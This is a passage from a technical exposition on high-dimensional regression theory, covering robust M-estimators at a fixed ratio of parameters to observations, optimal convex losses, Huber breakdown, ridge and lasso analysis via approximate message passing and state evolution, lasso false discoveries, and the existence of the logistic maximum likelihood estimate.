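and by the Sherman–Morrison formula each term equals bψ′(rᵢ)/(1 + bψ′(rᵢ)). The proximal operator satisfies prox(u) + bψ(prox(u)) = u, and differentiating this gives prox′(u) = 1/(1 + bψ′(prox(u))). So each term in the sum is 1 − prox′(uᵢ). Dividing by n,

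E[prox′(u; b)] = 1 − γ.

If yᵢ changes slightly, the residual changes by a fraction prox′(uᵢ) of that amount and the fitted value changes by the rest. The fitted values' fractions sum to p, the number of parameters, over all observations.

### Leaving out one feature

Now remove feature j instead, and let r̃ᵢ be the residuals of the fit on the other p − 1 features. The error β̂ − β₀ does not depend on β₀, so we can set all the true coefficients to zero. Starting from βⱼ = 0, a single Newton step gives

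β̂ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ xᵢⱼψ(r̃ᵢ) / Dⱼ,

where Dⱼ is the curvature of the objective along βⱼ once the other coefficients have readjusted. For squared loss the step is exact.

Given the residuals r̃ᵢ, the numerator is Gaussian with variance Σᵢ ψ(r̃ᵢ)², because the residuals come from a fit without column j and are therefore independent of it. This variance is close to n·E[ψ(prox(u))²], which equals n·E[(u − prox(u))²]/b² because bψ(prox(u)) = u − prox(u).

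The curvature Dⱼ is one over the j-th diagonal entry of H⁻¹. Those p entries are nearly equal and add up to about b, so Dⱼ ≈ p/b. Dividing the variance of the numerator by Dⱼ² cancels b, and each coefficient has variance n·E[(u − prox(u))²]/p². Summing over the p coefficients gives the second equation:

γe² = E[(u − prox(u; b))²].

For squared loss, prox(u) = u/(1 + b). The first equation gives 1/(1 + b) = 1 − γ, so u − prox(u) = γu. The second equation becomes γe² = γ²(σ² + e²), so e² = σ²γ/(1 − γ), as before.

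The absolute loss has no second derivative at zero, but its proximal operator is still simple. It sets u to zero when |u| ≤ b and otherwise moves u a distance b towards zero. Its slope is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the first equation reduces to the condition that |u| ≤ b with probability γ. A fraction γ of the residuals are therefore exactly zero, which is consistent with least absolute deviations fitting p of the observations exactly.

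With Gaussian errors, both equations can then be solved by hand. Let a be the number for which |Z| ≤ a with probability γ, let φ be the standard normal density, and let ζ = 2aφ(a) − a²(1 − γ). Then

e² = σ²(γ − ζ)/ζ.

In the simulations Bickel presents, with n = 1000 and 1000 repetitions, the average squared error differed from this formula by less than 2% at every ratio tried.

Neither proof covers the absolute loss or the Huber loss. Donoho and Montanari's proof requires Gaussian features and a strongly convex loss. El Karoui's allows non-Gaussian features with independent, identically distributed entries, but requires light-tailed errors and a smoother ψ than the Huber loss has. His main theorem also includes a ridge penalty, which he can let go to zero only under further conditions on the loss. The 2013 papers' results for the absolute and Huber losses therefore rest on the heuristic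 argument and on simulations.

### When maximum likelihood loses to least squares

Suppose the errors have the double-exponential density e^(−|x|)/2, whose variance is 2. Maximum likelihood is then least absolute deviations, and in fixed-dimension theory its squared error is half that of least squares.

Solving the two equations numerically gives the following excess risks. The last column is for the best convex loss, which the next subsection derives.

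| γ | Classical value for least absolute deviations | Least absolute deviations | Least squares | Best convex loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 10.5 | 8.00 | 7.9 |

Least squares and maximum likelihood are equally accurate at γ of about 0.3, the threshold El Karoui and coauthors reported. Above it, least squares is more accurate, even though the likelihood is exactly right. The advantage of maximum likelihood has already shrunk at ten observations per parameter, where its error is 78% of the least-squares error instead of 50%. Bickel also shows the reversal in simulations with only 100 observations.

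This is because the loss acts on prediction errors, which are distributed like ε + eZ, not ε. At γ = 0.5, the Gaussian part of the least-squares prediction error has variance 2, the same as ε. As γ rises further, the Gaussian part dominates, and squared loss is best for Gaussian noise.

The reversal requires errors of finite variance. With Cauchy errors, e² is infinite for least squares at every γ, so a robust loss is still necessary. A larger γ also does not favour squared loss in every comparison. With Gaussian errors, least squares is always better than least absolute deviations, but its advantage narrows as γ grows. The squared error of least absolute deviations is 1.57 times that of least squares in the classical limit, 1.49 times at γ = 0.5 and 1.34 times at γ = 0.9.

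### The best loss for known errors

Neither standard method uses the best loss. Bean, Bickel, El Karoui and Yu identified the best one in *Optimal M-estimation in high-dimensional regression* (2013), and Bean summarises the result in *High-dimensional regression* (2013). We can derive it from the two equations.

Let fₑ be the density of u = ε + eZ, let s = −fₑ′/fₑ be its score, and let I(u) = E[s(u)²] be its Fisher information. Write Ψ(u) = u − prox(u). The first equation says that E[Ψ′(u)] = γ, and integration by parts turns the left side into E[Ψ(u)s(u)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of E[Ψ(u)²]·I(u). The second equation replaces E[Ψ(u)²] by γe², which leaves

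e²·I(ε + eZ) ≥ γ.

No convex loss achieves an error below the value of e² at which the two sides are equal. For double-exponential errors and γ = 0.5, Bean gives e ≈ 1.35, or e² ≈ 1.82. The squared error of least squares is about 10% above this optimum, and that of maximum likelihood is about 28% above it.

Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires Ψ to be proportional to the score, and the two equations fix the constant:

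prox(u) = u − e²s(u).

The right-hand side is a standard formula for the posterior mean of ε given u = ε + eZ. With the best loss, each residual is therefore the best estimate of the noise in that observation, given the model's error in predicting it when fitted to the rest of the data.

The loss itself follows by inverting the proximal operator. Set b = 1, which only fixes the scale of ρ, and let G(x) = x²/2 + e² log fₑ(x). Then

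ρ(x) = G*(x) − x²/2,

where G*(x) is the largest value of xz − G(z) over all z, known as the convex conjugate of G. This loss depends on γ through e. When γ is close to zero, so is e, and ρ is proportional to −log f, which is maximum likelihood. As γ grows, the Gaussian noise blurs the density more, and the best loss looks more like squared loss. For Gaussian errors, the best loss is squared loss at every γ.

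For double-exponential errors, the loss has no closed form, but its shape follows from the formula. Blurring removes the kink of |x| at zero, so the loss is roughly quadratic there. Far from zero, the score tends to ±1 and the loss grows linearly. The loss therefore resembles a Huber loss, even though the errors contain no contamination.

The lower bound on e² holds for any error density that meets the regularity conditions, but a convex loss may fail to reach it. The proximal operator of a convex function has slope at most 1, and u − e²s(u) satisfies this only if log fₑ is concave. log fₑ is concave whenever log f is, and log f is concave for normal and double-exponential errors but not for Cauchy errors.

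Advani and Ganguli (2016), in *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, extend the link with posterior means to problems in which the coefficients also have a known distribution. When that distribution and the noise likelihood are both log-concave, they derive a convex loss and penalty whose minimiser has the same limiting squared error as the posterior mean. This loss and penalty are smoothed versions of the pair whose minimiser is the most probable coefficient vector. The derivation is heuristic, but the result is useful because minimising a convex function is usually much easier than averaging over a posterior distribution in p dimensions.

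### Huber's formula with new ingredients

Donoho and Montanari read the two equations as a corrected form of the classical variance formula. They call Ψ(u) = u − prox(u) the effective score and the distribution of ε + eZ the effective error distribution. Putting these in place of ψ and ε in Huber's formula gives

V = E[Ψ(u)²] / (E[Ψ′(u)])² = γe²/γ² = e²/γ.

The variance of each coefficient is e²/p, which equals V/n, so Huber's formula still holds with Ψ/b in place of ψ and u in place of ε. As γ goes to zero, e and b vanish, Ψ/b tends to ψ, and u tends to ε.

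This reading also explains why the classical optimum 1/I(f) is out of reach. Adding independent Gaussian noise lowers the Fisher information, and Donoho and Montanari use the inequality

I(ε + eZ) ≤ I(f)/(1 + e²I(f)).

Combining it with e²·I(ε + eZ) ≥ γ gives V ≥ 1/((1 − γ)I(f)), the leakage bound from the first section, which holds with equality for Gaussian errors. In the double-exponential example, I(f) = 1, so at γ = 0.5 the lower bound on the excess risk is 1, while the best convex loss achieves 1.82. The loss of efficiency for non-Gaussian errors is therefore larger than the factor 1/(1 − γ).

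Their proof uses approximate message passing (AMP), an algorithm explained in the next section. AMP starts from an arbitrary estimate, and its prediction errors contain extra Gaussian noise from the first step on. The variance of this noise changes with each iteration and converges to e².

They illustrate the result with n = 1000, p = 200 and a Huber loss with k = 3. 95% of the errors are standard normal and the other 5% equal 10. The two equations predict an excess risk of about 0.47, compared with 0.31 from the classical formula. On one simulated data set, the estimator's squared error was about 0.52. Over ten data sets, the algorithm's average error was very close to the prediction at each iteration.

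### How many outliers the Huber loss can take

The best loss depends on the full error distribution, which an analyst rarely knows. In 1964, Huber assumed only that a fraction 1 − η of the errors are standard normal and the rest can be anything, then chose the loss with the smallest worst-case variance. Classically, this is a Huber loss with a suitable k, and the worst-case variance is 1/I*, where I* is the smallest Fisher information of any error distribution with contamination η. This variance is finite for every η below 1.

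Bickel listed the corresponding question for a fixed ratio as open in 2012. In *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, Donoho and Montanari answered it within the family of Huber losses. With the best k, the worst-case variance is

V = 1/(I* − γ) if I* > γ, and infinite otherwise.

I* is the information in one observation under the worst contamination, and there are 1/γ observations per parameter, so the variance is finite only if the data contain more than one unit of information per parameter.

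With 5% contamination, I* is about 0.80. The worst-case variance is then 1.26 in the classical limit, 1.68 at γ = 0.2 and 3.38 at γ = 0.5. The breakdown occurs at about 46% contamination for γ = 0.2, but at only about 19% for γ = 0.5. Donoho and Montanari comment that the crystallographers' rule of at least five observations per parameter was very good advice. As contamination approaches the breakdown point, the best k falls to zero, where the Huber loss becomes the absolute loss. (Least squares breaks down with any positive fraction of arbitrarily large outliers.)

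A small simulation used n = 500, p = 250 and outliers at ±μ. With 5% contamination, the standard error multiplied by √n was 1.87 at μ = 5 and 1.84 at μ = 100, so more extreme outliers did not increase the error. The theoretical limit is √3.38, or 1.84. With 18.75% contamination, just below the breakdown point, the scaled error rose from 3.5 to 37.9 over the same range of μ.

The figure of 37.9 is more than three times the worst-case limit of roughly 12. A likely reason is that the share of outliers varies between samples of this size, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so a large minority of samples lie beyond the breakdown point. Close to that point, the limiting formula can greatly underestimate the error when there are only a few hundred observations.

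### Fixed feature matrices

Both leave-one-out steps in the derivation depend on the features being random. In a designed experiment, the researcher chooses the feature matrix, and only the errors are random. Lei and colleagues prove that, in this case, each estimated coefficient, taken individually, is still approximately normal at a fixed ratio, provided the matrix meets regularity conditions that a broad class of matrices satisfies. Their proof combines the leave-one-out argument with a second-order Poincaré inequality, which bounds how far a smooth function of many independent variables can be from normal.

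With Gaussian features, any linear combination of the coefficients with weights fixed in advance is approximately normal, because the error vector points in a random direction. This is consistent with Huber's result that some linear combination of the least-squares coefficients is not normal, because his combination depends on the feature matrix.

Lei and colleagues also give a counterexample, based on a design from the analysis of variance, in which the estimate of a single coefficient is not normally distributed. Suppose that p groups have n/p observations each, and that each coefficient is the mean response of one group. At γ = 0.5, each estimate depends on only two observations, however large n is, so its error need not be normal unless the errors in the observations are.

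This design also has no leakage, because the error in one group's coefficient does not affect predictions for another group. Least squares has an excess risk of exactly σ²γ, the classical value, at every γ. With three observations per group (γ = 1/3) and double-exponential errors, the excess risk is 0.64 for group medians, which minimise the absolute loss, and 0.67 for group means, whereas with Gaussian features at the same γ, least squares is already slightly better. A high ratio of parameters to observations is therefore not enough to produce the extra Gaussian noise, which comes from features that overlap by chance.

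### Adding a ridge penalty

El Karoui's theorem covers the objective (1/n)Σᵢ ρ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ) + (λ/2)‖β‖². The penalty adds nλ to the diagonal of H. Repeating the trace calculation changes the first equation to

E[prox′(u; b)] = 1 − γ + λb.

The derivatives of the fitted values with respect to their own responses now sum to less than p. Since prox′ is at most 1, b is at most γ/λ, and the equations still have a solution when γ ≥ 1.

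The theorem takes the true coefficients to be zero, and the second equation then stays the same. If β₀ has squared length s², the penalty also pulls the estimate away from the truth. The leave-one-feature-out step then gives

γe² = E[(u − prox(u; b))²] + λ²b²s²/γ.

For squared loss, these two equations reproduce the ridge risk of the previous section. The error of a robust estimator does not depend on β₀ unless a penalty is added, in which case it depends on s².

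Nevo and Ritov (2015), in *On Bayesian robust regression with diverging number of predictors*, argue for shrinking the coefficient estimates. When the signal strength is bounded, few coefficients can be much larger than their estimation errors, so an unpenalised estimator can make a negligible effect look large.

One Bayesian estimator assumes that each coefficient comes from one of two normal distributions, one wide and one very narrow. For smooth, log-concave error densities, its total squared error provably goes to zero even when the ratio of dimension to sample size stays fixed, which no convex loss can achieve without a penalty. The result relies on the strong assumption that the number of large coefficients is small compared with n/log n and that the sum of the squares of the others goes to zero.

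## The lasso

Ridge regression shrinks every coefficient but sets none to zero. The lasso shrinks coefficients and also sets some to zero, which should help when most of the true coefficients are zero. Its error has no closed form, but we can compute it by solving two fixed-point equations.

Let p/n tend to γ, which can be above or below 1, and let a fixed fraction ν of the p true coefficients be nonzero. The features are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, so each column of X has length close to 1 and the coefficients are of order one. We describe them by a random variable B whose distribution matches their histogram, so that B is nonzero with probability ν. The lasso minimises

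½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

Multiplying the features by √n and dividing the coefficients by √n recovers the scaling of the earlier sections and leaves the predictions, σ² and the excess risk unchanged. In this section's scaling, the excess risk is ‖β̂ − β₀‖²/n, or γ times the average squared error per coefficient, and the signal strength is s² = γE[B²]. A penalty of λ here corresponds to λ/√n in the objective of the first section.

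### Approximate message passing

If the columns of X were exactly orthogonal with length 1, the lasso could be solved in one step. Each entry of Xᵀy would equal the true coefficient plus noise, and the lasso would move it towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. This operation is again the proximal operator of the absolute value, called soft thresholding and written η(x; θ) for a threshold θ.

Random columns overlap slightly, so each entry of Xᵀy also picks up interference from all the other coefficients. An iterative algorithm can reduce the interference by subtracting the current fit and thresholding again. Approximate message passing (AMP), which Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, introduced for recovering signals from few measurements, does this with one extra term. It starts from β⁰ = 0 and z⁰ = y and repeats three steps:

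1. Form the effective observations hᵗ = βᵗ + Xᵀzᵗ.
2. Threshold them: βᵗ⁺¹ = η(hᵗ; θₜ).
3. Update the residuals: zᵗ⁺¹ = y − Xβᵗ⁺¹ + (kₜ₊₁/n)zᵗ, where kₜ₊₁ is the number of nonzero entries in βᵗ⁺¹.

Physicists call the last term in step 3 the Onsager term. In step 1, observation i adds xᵢⱼzᵢ to coefficient j. If that coefficient is nonzero after thresholding, the fitted value at observation i rises by xᵢⱼ²zᵢ, which is about zᵢ/n. Summed over the k nonzero coefficients, these changes move the fitted value towards yᵢ by about (k/n)zᵢ, only because observation i helped to produce the fit. The Onsager term adds this amount back, so zᵢ behaves like the error in predicting yᵢ from the other observations.

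This correction keeps the errors Gaussian. The noise in hⱼ is the sum of xᵢⱼzᵢ over observations i, which is close to normal if zᵢ hardly depends on xᵢⱼ beyond the contribution of the true coefficient. Without the correction, the dependence builds up from one iteration to the next. In simulations, Donoho and colleagues found that plain iterative thresholding, which lacks the correction, does not follow the Gaussian prediction and recovers noticeably fewer signals, even with its threshold tuned.

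### State evolution

Suppose for a moment that each iteration used a fresh random matrix X. The Onsager term would then be unnecessary, and the effective observations would satisfy

hᵗ − β₀ = Xᵀε + (I − XᵀX)(βᵗ − β₀).

Each entry of the first term has variance σ². The entries of I − XᵀX are approximately independent with variance 1/n, so the second term adds ‖βᵗ − β₀‖²/n. Each effective observation is therefore distributed like B + τₜZ, with Z standard normal and

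τₜ² = σ² + ‖βᵗ − β₀‖²/n.

The effective noise variance τₜ² is also the test error of βᵗ, since the second term is the excess risk. Thresholding the effective observations gives the next estimate, and hence the next noise level:

τₜ₊₁² = σ² + γE[(η(B + τₜZ; θₜ) − B)²], starting from τ₀² = σ² + γE[B²].

This recursion is called state evolution. It tracks an algorithm with p unknowns through a single number.

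Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, proved that state evolution remains exact as n grows when every iteration uses the same Gaussian matrix X, for any fixed number of iterations. Their proof conditions on all the previous iterates, which reveal X only through its products with a few vectors and leave the rest of X random. The Onsager term cancels the part that the earlier iterations have revealed.

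Now set the threshold to a constant multiple of the noise, θₜ = aτₜ. The recursion converges to a unique fixed point as long as a is not too small, and the limit solves

τ² = σ² + γE[(η(B + τZ; aτ) − B)²].

### From the algorithm to the lasso

A fixed point of AMP satisfies z = y − Xβ + (k/n)z, so the ordinary residual y − Xβ equals (1 − k/n)z. Step 2 means that the entries of Xᵀz equal ±aτ for the nonzero coefficients and lie between −aτ and aτ for the others. Multiplying by 1 − k/n turns this into the condition for a lasso minimum, with penalty aτ(1 − k/n). Since a coefficient is nonzero when its effective observation exceeds the threshold,

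λ = aτ(1 − γP(|B + τZ| > aτ)).

These two equations determine a and τ for any λ > 0. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices*, proved that the lasso's excess risk converges to τ² − σ². More generally, the pairs of estimated and true coefficients have the same limiting distribution as the pair (η(B + τZ; aτ), B). Only the variance of the noise ε matters, so the noise need not be Gaussian. Replica calculations had produced such formulas earlier, but without proof.

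The hard part of the proof is to show that AMP approaches the lasso solution. When p > n, the squared loss is flat in some directions, so two vectors with nearly the same objective could be far apart. Bayati and Montanari show that near the AMP solution, the penalty rules out almost all such directions. The remaining directions involve only columns whose coefficients are nonzero or close to becoming nonzero. There are fewer than n of these columns, and they are far enough from linear dependence that the squared loss is curved in those directions. The theorem lets n go to infinity first, and then the number of iterations. Donoho and Montanari later used the same strategy for the unpenalised robust estimators of the previous section.

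Each lasso residual is 1 − k/n times the corresponding prediction error, where k is now the number of selected features. The factor for least squares was 1 − γ, so k replaces the total number of parameters, p. Dividing the residuals by the lasso factor also gives the estimator β̂ + Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂)/(1 − k/n), which is distributed like β₀ + τZ and is the starting point for "debiased" confidence intervals.

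### A worked example

Bayati and Montanari test the formula with n/p = 0.64 (γ ≈ 1.56) and σ² = 0.2. Each coefficient is +1 with probability 0.064, −1 with probability 0.064, and otherwise zero, so s² is also 0.2.

Take a = 1.5. State evolution starts at τ² = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.400, moves to 0.359 and 0.352, and settles at 0.350. The excess risk is therefore 0.150. A true zero exceeds the threshold with probability 2Φ(−1.5) = 0.134, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and a true ±1 does so with probability 0.576. Together, 19% of the coefficients are nonzero, or 0.297 per observation. The penalty is

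λ = 1.5 × 0.592 × (1 − 0.297) = 0.62.

The training error is 0.703² × 0.350 = 0.173, about half the test error. About 61% of the selected features have a true coefficient of zero, even though this λ is almost exactly the best for prediction.

In the simulations with p between 200 and 2000, the measured errors were close to the formula's predictions once there were a few hundred variables. They were also close for three kinds of non-Gaussian matrix, including gene-expression data and hospital records.

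By the formula of the ridge section, however, the best ridge estimator has an excess risk of 0.146, slightly less than the lasso's. The nonzero coefficients are too small here for the lasso to tell them apart from noise. The comparison changes when they grow and everything else stays the same:

| Size of nonzero coefficients | Predicting zero | Best ridge | Best lasso |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.150 |
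| 2 | 0.800 | 0.446 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 0.864 | 0.305 |
| 10 | 20.000 | 7.531 | 0.305 |

The ridge error keeps growing with the signal, while the lasso error levels off. (Neither is necessarily the best convex penalty for such signals.)

### The largest error and exact recovery

The levelling off follows from how soft thresholding treats zeros and large coefficients. With noise of variance τ² and threshold aτ, a true zero has an expected squared error of τ²r₀(a), where

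r₀(a) = 2(1 + a²)Φ(−a) − 2aφ(a).

A very large coefficient has an error of (1 + a²)τ², of which τ² comes from noise and a²τ² from shrinkage. This is also the worst case for a nonzero coefficient. Averaging over zeros and nonzeros and choosing the best a gives

M(ν) = the minimum over a of ν(1 + a²) + (1 − ν)r₀(a).

In the worst case, the fixed-point equation is therefore τ² = σ² + γM(ν)τ², which makes the excess risk

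σ²γM(ν) / (1 − γM(ν)).

Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, derived this formula for the lasso with the best λ. In the example, M(0.128) is about 0.387, and the largest possible excess risk is 0.305. With coefficients of size 3, the excess risk is already very close to this maximum.

The worst-case error is finite only if γM(ν) < 1. In the example, this holds when fewer than about 30% of the coefficients are nonzero. Above that fraction, some signals make the error arbitrarily large, whatever the penalty.

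The same condition determines whether the lasso can recover a signal exactly in the noiseless case with p > n. When σ² = 0, the fixed-point equation has a solution at τ = 0, which corresponds to perfect recovery. State evolution reaches it if each iteration reduces τ². When τ is small, every nonzero coefficient is large compared with τ, so each iteration multiplies τ² by about γ[ν(1 + a²) + (1 − ν)r₀(a)]. Because the update function is concave, a factor below 1 near zero ensures convergence from any starting point. With the best a, keeping the factor below 1 again requires γM(ν) < 1. This condition depends on the number of nonzero coefficients but not on their sizes.

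Solving for the number of nonzero coefficients k gives the largest recoverable value:

k/n = the maximum over a of (1 − γr₀(a)) / (1 + a² − r₀(a)).

For p = 10,000, this threshold is about 1,930 nonzero coefficients with 5,000 observations and about 190 with 1,000 observations. Slightly sparser signals are recovered exactly with probability tending to one, and slightly denser ones almost never.

David Donoho and Jared Tanner had already proved that the limit of the lasso as λ goes to zero has such a sharp transition. This limit picks the solution of y = Xβ with the smallest sum of absolute values. They counted the faces of randomly projected polytopes and obtained a much more complicated expression for the transition's location. The 2009 paper found that the two curves agree to numerical precision. In its simulations of AMP with p = 1000, the transition occurred in the same place.

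### Comparison with sparse rates

Most theory for the lasso assumes much sparser signals. Its central result is that the excess risk is at most a constant times σ²k log(p/k)/n, which goes to zero if k log(p/k) grows more slowly than n. The fixed-ratio formula is consistent with this. When ν is small, the best threshold multiple a is close to √(2 log(1/ν)), so M(ν) is about 2ν log(1/ν) and the worst-case excess risk is about

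2σ²(k/n) log(p/k).

The two theories therefore give the same rate, and the fixed-ratio theory also gives the constant factor, 2. With n = 250, p = 1000 and k = 18, this approximation gives 0.58σ² and the full formula gives 0.63σ².

Sparse rate theory applies to any feature matrix that meets certain conditions, including fixed matrices and cases where p is far larger than n. Researchers can use it to work out how many more observations a study needs if it measures ten times as many irrelevant features. But bounds with unspecified constants are too imprecise to determine whether the lasso beats ridge regression on a given problem, or which λ is best. Maleki and colleagues raise a related problem with the minimax approach, which compares methods by their worst-case error. Many methods are optimal by this criterion, so it does not help to choose between them.

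The choice of λ shows how much the constants can matter. Rate theory suggests a penalty of the order of σ√(2 log(p/k)), the typical size of the largest spurious correlations with the noise, which is 0.91 in the example above. If the nonzero coefficients are very large, the fixed-point equations give an excess risk of about 0.60 at this penalty and 0.305 at the best penalty, about 0.29, even though both penalties attain the same rate.

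We can answer such questions with the fixed-ratio theory, but only if the matrix is random and of a known type and we have information about the distribution of the coefficients. The theory describes averages over many coefficients, so it does not by itself guarantee anything about a particular one.

### False discoveries on the lasso path

The two theories seem to differ most on variable selection. Sparse theory gives conditions under which the lasso selects exactly the right features, but when a fixed fraction of the coefficients is nonzero, the lasso fails to do so even if the signals are extremely strong.

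Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1010 observations of 1000 independent features with variance 1. The 200 true features had coefficients of 4, the others had coefficients of zero, and the noise had variance 1. This is an easy problem, since the 200 largest least-squares estimates almost certainly belong to the 200 true features. They then lowered λ from a large value and recorded the order in which features entered the lasso model. Over 100 repetitions, only about 32 true features entered on average before the first false one. By the time all 200 had entered, between 22 and 54 false features had entered too, and on average 15% of the selected features were false.

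The fixed-point equation explains these numbers. Suppose there is no noise and all the true coefficients have the same size M. When half of them have entered, the threshold aτ equals M. Dividing the equation by τ² then removes M, and for this γ and ν the solution is a = 2.57. A true zero exceeds the threshold with probability 2Φ(−2.57), about 1%, so the 800 zeros produce about 8 false discoveries alongside 100 true ones. Su and colleagues plot a single run, which had 9. Stronger signals do not reduce the number of false discoveries, because τ grows in proportion to M.

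This is a side effect of shrinkage. The lasso needs a high threshold to exclude variables whose true coefficients are zero, but a high threshold also shrinks the coefficients of the variables it selects. The signal lost to shrinkage stays in the residuals and acts as noise for all the other coefficients. If k is small compared with n/log p, this noise is too weak to matter, which is why exact selection is possible in the sparse theory.

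Su and colleagues prove that the problem is unavoidable for the lasso. For given γ and ν, they derive a curve that gives the smallest possible share of false discoveries for each share of true features found. With probability tending to one, no λ beats this curve by more than a negligible amount, even if it is chosen after looking at the data. The most favourable signals combine very strong and very weak ones. For the simulated γ and ν, the smallest possible share of false discoveries is about 2% when the model includes half of the true features and 15.4% when it includes all of them.

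With fewer observations than features, the lasso may never find all the true features. For n/p = 0.3, exact recovery is possible only if at most about 8.7% of the coefficients are nonzero. If 15% are nonzero, the lasso can find at most 68% of the true features.

The curve is also useful for quite sparse signals. Su and colleagues took n = 250, p = 1000 and k = 18 nonzero coefficients of about 9.3. These values just satisfy the sparse theory's condition n > 2k log p. With noise of variance 1, an average of 13.4% of the selected features were false when the last true feature entered the model. Without noise, the average was 1.7%, almost exactly the value on the curve.

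A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients does not shrink the ones it keeps. Su and colleagues prove that, for ν < 1/γ and equal nonzero coefficients, the resulting estimator's shares of false discoveries and missed features both tend to zero as the coefficients grow. However, computing it can take time exponential in p. The lasso is therefore better suited to narrowing down a list of candidate features than to producing the final list.

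### Correlated features

All of these results assume independent features. *The Lasso with general Gaussian designs with applications to hypothesis testing* (Celentano, Montanari and Wei, 2020) extended the theory to Gaussian features with covariance Σ/n. The extension holds when the eigenvalues of Σ stay between two positive constants and the coefficients are sufficiently sparse, at least approximately.

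With correlated features, thresholding each coefficient separately no longer works. Instead, the lasso estimate behaves like the solution of a simpler lasso problem, in which the matrix is fixed and the data are

Σ^(1/2)β₀ + τg,

where g is a vector of p independent standard normal variables. The estimator for this problem minimises

(ζ/2)‖Σ^(1/2)β₀ + τg − Σ^(1/2)β‖² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|.

As before, two equations determine τ and ζ. The effective noise τ² is σ² plus the excess risk in the simpler problem, and ζ is 1 minus the expected number of nonzero coefficients per observation. For Σ = I, the estimator reduces to soft thresholding with threshold λ/ζ = aτ, and the equations are those of Bayati and Montanari. For most other covariances, one has to compute the expectations by simulation.

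Celentano and colleagues also give a finite-sample bound on the probability that the lasso's error differs from its predicted value by more than a given amount. The bound falls exponentially in n and, under their sparsity condition, holds for a whole range of λ at once. The original theorem covered each λ separately, so it did not apply when the data determined the penalty. The new bound implies that a λ computed in advance from the fixed-point equations does almost as well as the best λ for the particular data set.

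## Logistic regression and margin classifiers

Logistic regression predicts an outcome with two possible values, such as whether a patient has a disease. It has two problems that the linear methods did not have. The unpenalised estimate may not exist, and when it does, its coefficients are too large on average.

Code the response as y = ±1 and let the features be independent standard Gaussians. The logistic model assumes that

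P(y = 1 given x) = F(xᵀβ₀), with F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The score xᵀβ₀ then has variance s². Maximum likelihood minimises Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢxᵢᵀβ), where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic loss. The signed score yᵢxᵢᵀβ is positive when β classifies observation i correctly.

### When the estimate exists

If some vector b makes every signed score positive, a hyperplane separates the two classes. Multiplying b by ever larger constants then pushes the logistic loss towards zero, but no finite vector reaches zero, so the loss has no minimiser. Software that tries to find one returns very large coefficients or a warning.

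Without any signal, the labels are fair coin flips. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the probability that n points in general position are linearly separable then equals the probability of getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses. This probability is one half when n = 2p. For large n, it jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as γ = p/n passes 1/2, the same threshold that Gardner and Derrida computed for the perceptron.

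Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for data with signal. Let V = y·xᵀβ₀/s, the signed score along the direction of β₀. Its density is 2F(sv)φ(v), where φ is the standard normal density. With Z standard normal and independent of V, and a₊ short for the larger of a and 0, the threshold is

γ* = the minimum over t of E[(−tV − Z)₊²].

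With probability tending to one, the estimate exists if γ < γ* and does not exist if γ > γ*.

The formula comes from considering a vector with component t along β₀ and a perpendicular component of length 1, chosen without looking at the data. Its signed scores are distributed like tV + Z, and (−tV − Z)₊ is the amount by which a score falls short of zero. Fitting the perpendicular component to the data can remove a mean squared shortfall of up to γ, so the classes are separable once γ exceeds the smallest mean squared shortfall over t. Without signal, the best t is 0 and this minimum is E[(−Z)₊²] = 1/2, which is Cover's result.

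Evaluating the formula numerically gives:

| Signal strength s² | Error rate of the true β₀ | Threshold γ* | Observations needed per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 11% | 0.19 | 5.4 |

A stronger signal makes the classes easier to separate, so the estimate needs more data to exist. For a given variance of the score, correlation between the features does not change the threshold, and neither does fitting an intercept when the two classes are equally common. Unequal classes lower the threshold. For example, it is 0.255 when 90% of the responses are positive and the features have no effect. In simulations with n = 4000, Candès and Sur found that the estimate always existed when γ was below 0.24 and never when γ was above 0.28. The range of γ in which both outcomes are likely has a width of order 1/√n. *The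 existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to many other models for binary responses and to elliptical feature distributions, which include the Gaussian.

### Three equations for the estimate

Below the threshold, the estimate has the form

β̂ = αβ₀ + a random vector perpendicular to β₀,

where the squared length of the random vector tends to a constant e². If we fit the model without observation i, the signed score of that observation behaves like

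U = αsV + eZ.

Putting the observation back changes the signed score from Uᵢ to about prox(Uᵢ; b), where prox is the proximal operator of ℓ. This is the same step as in robust regression. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, give three equations for the three unknowns, which we can write as

E[V(U − prox(U; b))] = 0,

γe² = E[(U − prox(U; b))²],

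E[prox′(U; b)] = 1 − γ.

The last two equations are the same as for robust regression and follow from the same leave-one-out arguments, because the directions perpendicular to β₀ carry no signal. The first equation is new and follows from the gradient Σᵢ ℓ′(mᵢ)yᵢxᵢ being zero at the minimum, where mᵢ is the fitted signed score. Taking the component along β₀ gives Σᵢ Vᵢℓ′(mᵢ) = 0. By the definition of the proximal operator, bℓ′(mᵢ) = Uᵢ − mᵢ. Substituting this and averaging over observations gives the first equation.

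The unknowns have the following meanings:

- α is the factor by which the estimate inflates the true coefficients;
- e² is the total variance of the random error, so each coefficient has variance e²/p around α times its true value;
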